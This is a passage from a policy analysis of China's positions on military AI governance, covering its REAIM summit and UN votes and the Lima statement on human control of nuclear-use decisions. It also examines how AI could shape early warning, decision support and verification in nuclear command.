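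Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. He repeated the main points of China's earlier papers, called on countries to support the UN "in playing its due role" and asked for governance frameworks based on broad consensus, according to a ministry readout translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The translated readout contains no criticism of Pathways to Action and no reason for declining it.

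Jin Liang, a journalist at Beijing Daily, a newspaper run by the Communist Party's Beijing committee, wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and feared that the rules would entrench Western dominance, Geopolitechs reported. Jin added that China was catching up in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it independently. Jin also argued that the declaration was too general and too hard to enforce to be worth signing. These arguments are hard to reconcile, since a text too weak to restrain anyone would hardly have limited China's freedom. A party newspaper is unlikely to stray far from official thinking, but Jin did not speak for the government.

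### China's votes at the UN

If China didn't back the two later REAIM documents because it prefers the UN, it should be more willing to support similar texts there. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

The Assembly adopted the first of these, resolution 79/239, in 2024, and China submitted its views in the process that followed in April 2025. The successor, resolution 80/58, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it. The United Nations did not list China among the states that opposed it or abstained, so China must have voted in favor or, much less plausibly for a permanent member of the Security Council, not voted at all. China did not take the floor to explain its vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results,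 and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

China's conduct on these resolutions supports the claim about the UN, but the comparison is imperfect. The 2025 resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for states to discuss military AI. Whatever the venue, backing a discussion is easier than endorsing a list of things armed forces should do.

A second resolution that year, proposed by Mexico, concerned the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* called it the General Assembly's first attempt to address them. In the text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), states demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons, including systems that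 use AI. The demand applies to whole systems, so it is much broader than the Lima statement and resembles the Seoul sentence.

The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, with 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. China abstained, along with India and Pakistan. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the other four nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty voted against it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. Russia argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first.

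China also explained its vote, but Mennesson and Harjani report only that its reasoning was "similar to that of the other" nuclear-weapon states. This could mean the Western objection or the Russian one. China may have wanted to protect future uses of AI in its command systems because of their potential benefits. Or it may have objected to the forum because it wanted nuclear-armed states to talk first, which would be hard to reconcile with its usual preference for open talks at the UN.

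An official Chinese statement from the day before the committee vote suggests another motive. China's representative, speaking about a different resolution, objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said countries should take such measures voluntarily and according to their own conditions (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025, automatic transcript). Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies affirming human control of their command systems. A government that regards transparency as voluntary would dislike that request even if it agreed that humans should control these systems.

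China's abstention does not mean that it had gone back on the Lima statement. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that India also abstained while stating that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. India's representative added that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatize a whole technology. Australia, which voted in favor, told the committee that the resolution supported existing commitments by China and the three Western nuclear powers. By abstaining, China was more favorable to the text than any other nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, though its general language on human control might suggest stronger support.

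The resolution also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. It is unclear from a search whether states have voted on it again.

### Weighing the explanations

Of the possible explanations, China's preference for working through the UN is the best supported by Chinese statements. Its officials expressed this preference at The Hague and in A Coruña, and China's conduct on the general military AI resolutions fits it. But officials did not give it as their reason for not endorsing the later documents, and in 2023 China promoted the UN while also endorsing a REAIM document. The preference probably mattered more once the documents became more detailed and South Korea planned to take them to the UN. It does not explain China's abstention on nuclear command, since Mexico had brought that text to the UN, the forum China says it wants.

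Dislike of Western-led forums is harder to separate from this. Chinese spokespeople regularly object to closed circles of countries, and Jin made a similar complaint about Pathways to Action. The complaint fits REAIM poorly, because China attended all three summits and was free to endorse each document. Kenya and Singapore helped host the Seoul summit, and Pakistan, a close partner of China, endorsed the 2026 text. But REAIM's two founders are American allies, and in 2024 Beijing could reasonably have seen the Blueprint as suiting Washington. That view was less plausible in 2026, when Washington didn't endorse the text either.

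The case that the nuclear wording put China off rests on what it has and hasn't accepted. In Lima, China affirmed human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it did not support either text that extended human control to the systems around that decision. This suggests that Beijing wants to keep its options open on AI in early warning and command. The inference is reasonable for resolution 80/23, which deals only with that subject. It is weaker for Seoul, because states had to accept or reject the Blueprint as a whole and no Chinese official is known to have singled out the nuclear sentence.

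The remaining explanation, which Jin put forward and many foreign observers would find natural, is that China wants to keep its armed forces free of outside constraint. Dawn reported that Brekelmans, speaking in A Coruña, described this as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. But the summit documents restrict very little. France and the United Kingdom endorsed Pathways to Action without giving up any weapon, and China's own papers contain stronger demands for human control.

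A more convincing version of this explanation is that China wanted to protect military secrets. Over three summits, REAIM moved from inviting states to write strategies to encouraging them to exchange details of weapons reviews and consider visits to facilities. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the 2026 process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, though she did not single out China. In A Coruña, Li promised that China would keep its military AI policy transparent, but publishing a policy reveals much less than letting foreign officers see how a military tests its weapons, which China has not offered to do.

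## What does the nuclear promise cover in practice, and can it be checked?

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could be used in the steps around that decision without clearly breaking the promise. Outsiders cannot check compliance, because the promise concerns software and procedures that governments keep secret.

### A reported launch, step by step

Suppose that, during a crisis over Taiwan, a Chinese satellite detects a burst of heat over the missile fields of Montana. An intercontinental missile would take roughly half an hour to reach China. China's satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command center within three to four minutes, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). China's leaders would then have about 25 minutes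 to confirm the attack, decide what to do and, if they want to fire before the warheads land, launch their own missiles.

Early-warning software must first tell a missile's exhaust from a forest fire or a gas flare. Existing warning systems are already partly automated, and AI could improve how they process, verify and present information, as Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). Someone has to set the confidence threshold at which the software raises an alarm. A low threshold produces more false alarms, and a high one makes the software more likely to miss a real attack. The Lima statement doesn't restrict any of this, because detecting a launch is not a decision to use nuclear weapons.

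Officers then assess the threat by checking the satellite alert against large ground radars, which can detect missiles thousands of kilometers away. AI could combine the two sources, count the missiles and predict where they will land. It could also estimate whether they are part of an attack or a test, but there is little data to train it for that. There have been few nuclear crises to learn from, as Su, Wan and colleagues point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025). The promise does not clearly apply to this assessment either, although every later step depends on it.

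Meanwhile, staff prepare options for a response. A decision-support system could work out which missiles are available, match them to targets and rank the possible strikes. Kimball (2026) warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that leaders with little time to act could receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms. The promise doesn't specify who may draw up that list, but if it offers three ways to strike and no option to wait, the leader has less control than it appears.

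In China, the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The promise clearly applies to that decision, and it rules out a machine that launches without a human order, even if the leaders are dead or out of contact. It is less clear whether the promise allows a leader to order in peacetime that missiles fire automatically if sensors report a large attack. A government could claim that a human had made the decision in advance, because the Lima statement does not specify when the human has to decide.

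Finally, someone has to send the order. According to an American study cited by Saalman (2026) in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, China's order would most likely go from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint campaign command. AI could find communication links that still work, detect jamming and assign missiles to targets. The promise doesn't clearly restrict these tasks. But a program that invented or altered an order would break the promise, because no human would have made that decision.

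### How software can shape a human decision

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgment, or to accept it without checking. John Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI center, expects this tendency to be dangerous in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), he adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they see. For example, an intelligence summary could draw on a language model used far outside the nuclear system and reach the leader without any note that AI was involved.

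Even a very accurate warning system can mislead. Suppose a hypothetical program checks 10,000 heat signals a year and wrongly calls one in 100,000 an attack, which produces a false alarm about once every ten years. If real attacks come once in a thousand years, false alarms will outnumber real ones by a hundred to one. An alarm alone would then mean only about a 1 percent chance of a real attack, but a leader who hears that the program is "99.999 percent accurate" may think an attack is almost certain. A real attack is more likely during a crisis, but the leader would still need other evidence, and short warning times leave little chance to gather it.

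In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system showed only a handful of missiles. He might have found it harder to disagree with a system that also gave reasons and recommended a response. Better AI would make fewer mistakes, but it could also make people more likely to defer to it, because they tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

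AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. According to Saalman, a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning could reduce misjudgment. AI could also give leaders more time to think by confirming or dismissing an alarm sooner, but this would help only if they used the extra minutes to deliberate instead of planning for a faster launch.

### What is known of Chinese practice

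China's leaders want AI throughout their armed forces. According to Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), they call this goal "intelligentization", the stage after warfare based on computer networks, and the armed forces treat 2035 as an important milestone. Chinese military writers expect AI to help commanders understand a battlefield and act faster than their opponents.

These plans do not show that China uses AI in nuclear command and control. Yuan found little public information on the subject and no detailed Chinese discussion of China's own work, though there are reports of AI in systems connected to nuclear command. Chinese analysts write mainly about other powers. They place little trust in AI for nuclear command and stress human intervention, citing errors that nobody can explain and the danger of miscalculating under time pressure. Their writing is evidence of expert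 opinion, but it doesn't show what the armed forces have installed.

*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The review found that Chinese military researchers fear AI could help the United States locate and strike China's nuclear missiles. Two Tsinghua University scholars argued in 2018 that AI could upset the nuclear balance even without making a disarming strike possible, by making retaliation less credible. A country that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them before they are destroyed, and therefore to want faster warning of an attack.

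China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It repeated this in two white papers in 2025 and said it keeps its forces at the minimum level that national security requires. Su and colleagues report that Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of the missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy weapons landed. Yang is a Chinese source for the claim that China can launch on warning (fire after detecting an attack but before the first warhead explodes), but he did not speak for the government.

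The US Department of Defense describes the same capability as a work in progress, saying China "probably made progress" in 2024 toward what the department calls an early warning counterstrike. Its evidence includes two new satellites that likely carry infrared sensors, and a December 2024 exercise in which China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. The department also estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for this purpose. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian did not address these details when asked. He accused Washington of creating a pretext to upgrade its own nuclear forces, according to The Edge Singapore.

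Independent estimates of the size of China's forces broadly support the American figures. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates about 620 and says China had loaded hundreds of missiles into silos by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

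These numbers do not show when China would fire. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of a change in doctrine than its growing number of warheads. The inference is reasonable, but a country can build the means to launch on warning without deciding to rely on them. Su and colleagues note that there is no direct evidence that AI is part of the effort.

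Launching on warning is compatible with no first use, China's oldest nuclear promise, only if the warning is correct. If China fired because of a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first. A move toward launch on warning would make the promise depend on sensors and software that the Lima statement does not clearly cover.

### Does the promise matter?

Supporters of the Lima statement can point out that it required little of either country and gave two rivals a principle to build on. The Pentagon's report describes China as unwilling to advance talks on reducing nuclear risks, except on human control. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than agreements on either subject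 alone.

The promise may have changed little in practice, because neither country appears to have planned to let AI make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan, who welcomes the statement, wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making. But he expects this to become more likely if states don't agree on limits, which is a reason to settle the principle early.

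That defense works for the decision itself but not for the steps around it, where AI is more likely to spread. According to Kimball, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large amounts of data. The United States also told the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that it would always keep a human "in the loop" when informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Both statements can be true, because a human in the loop does not limit how much of the analysis AI does. Kimball considers the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient".

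The Lima statement exists partly because it is vague. China affirmed a sentence that defined none of its terms, then abstained on the UN resolution that extended human control to command systems. Insisting on precision in Lima might have produced no agreement. But a vague norm needs to be repeated and developed, and China has done little of either. Its November 2025 white paper omitted the Lima sentence.

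Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons privately raise a different objection, that praising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The Lima statement does not call any such use acceptable, so the objection is stronger as a warning against treating the promise as a substitute for disarmament. The promise is still worth keeping, but it addresses the danger that was already least likely.

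### Making the promise more precise

Kimball thinks states could verify a freeze on launchers from a distance because satellites can count missile silos, but satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a program assesses the warnings inside a bunker. An inspector would need to see the code, the data and the operating procedures, and that knowledge could help a rival deceive or disable the system. The operators could also install different software after the inspector left. Most proposals therefore aim to clarify the promise or make cheating riskier, without proving that a state complies.

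China and the United States could start by agreeing on definitions. They could list the tasks in nuclear command and control, mark which ones need a human, and specify whether that person must approve each action or only be able to stop it. To do so, they would first need a shared meaning for "nuclear command, control and communications". According to Su and colleagues, in China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers a much wider set of infrastructure. Each government may also prefer to avoid definitions that limit its options.

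Exchanges on doctrine would let officials explain how they apply the principle and which uses of AI by the other side would alarm them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems at their Washington summit. China has been avoiding such talks and cites American policy on Taiwan as a reason, so the obstacle is political as well as technical. Exchanges would also require each side to trust statements it could not check.

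The two countries could develop shared standards for testing warning software without sharing the software. A standard might require tests with false signals, missing data and deliberate tampering, and set a limit on false alarms. But there is no data from real nuclear attacks to test against, and publishing the results would reveal weaknesses. The countries could share test methods and keep the results secret. That would improve safety, but outsiders would have to trust what each government said about its results.

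Under Kimball's stricter proposal, nuclear states would physically disconnect AI used in early warning from the systems that can launch weapons, would not use AI to select nuclear targets, and would report regularly to an international group of experts. Physical separation would stop a faulty program from firing a missile, but a leader could still believe a false warning. China would resist the reporting because it treats nuclear transparency as voluntary.

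A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, such as an uncrewed submarine that chooses when to attack, would be narrower. No such weapon is thought to be in service, so most states would give up little. Su and colleagues warn that the ban might have to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise claim that its nuclear system was conventional. Including those vehicles would extend the ban to many more weapons and make agreement harder. Inspectors could examine a vehicle more easily than a command network, but checking its software would pose the same problem.

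Yuan recommends that the five recognized nuclear powers turn their separate commitments into a common one. All five have already made some kind of statement on human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. They also endorsed procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis, according to Su, Chernavskikh and Wan in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Russia reported in May 2026 that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, and China has affirmed the Lima statement.

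The five nuclear-weapon states could probably adopt the Lima sentence most easily. That would add Russia, France and the United Kingdom to the commitment, but it would not cover warning or planning. The 2022 wording would cover much more, but China declined to endorse nearly identical language in Seoul.
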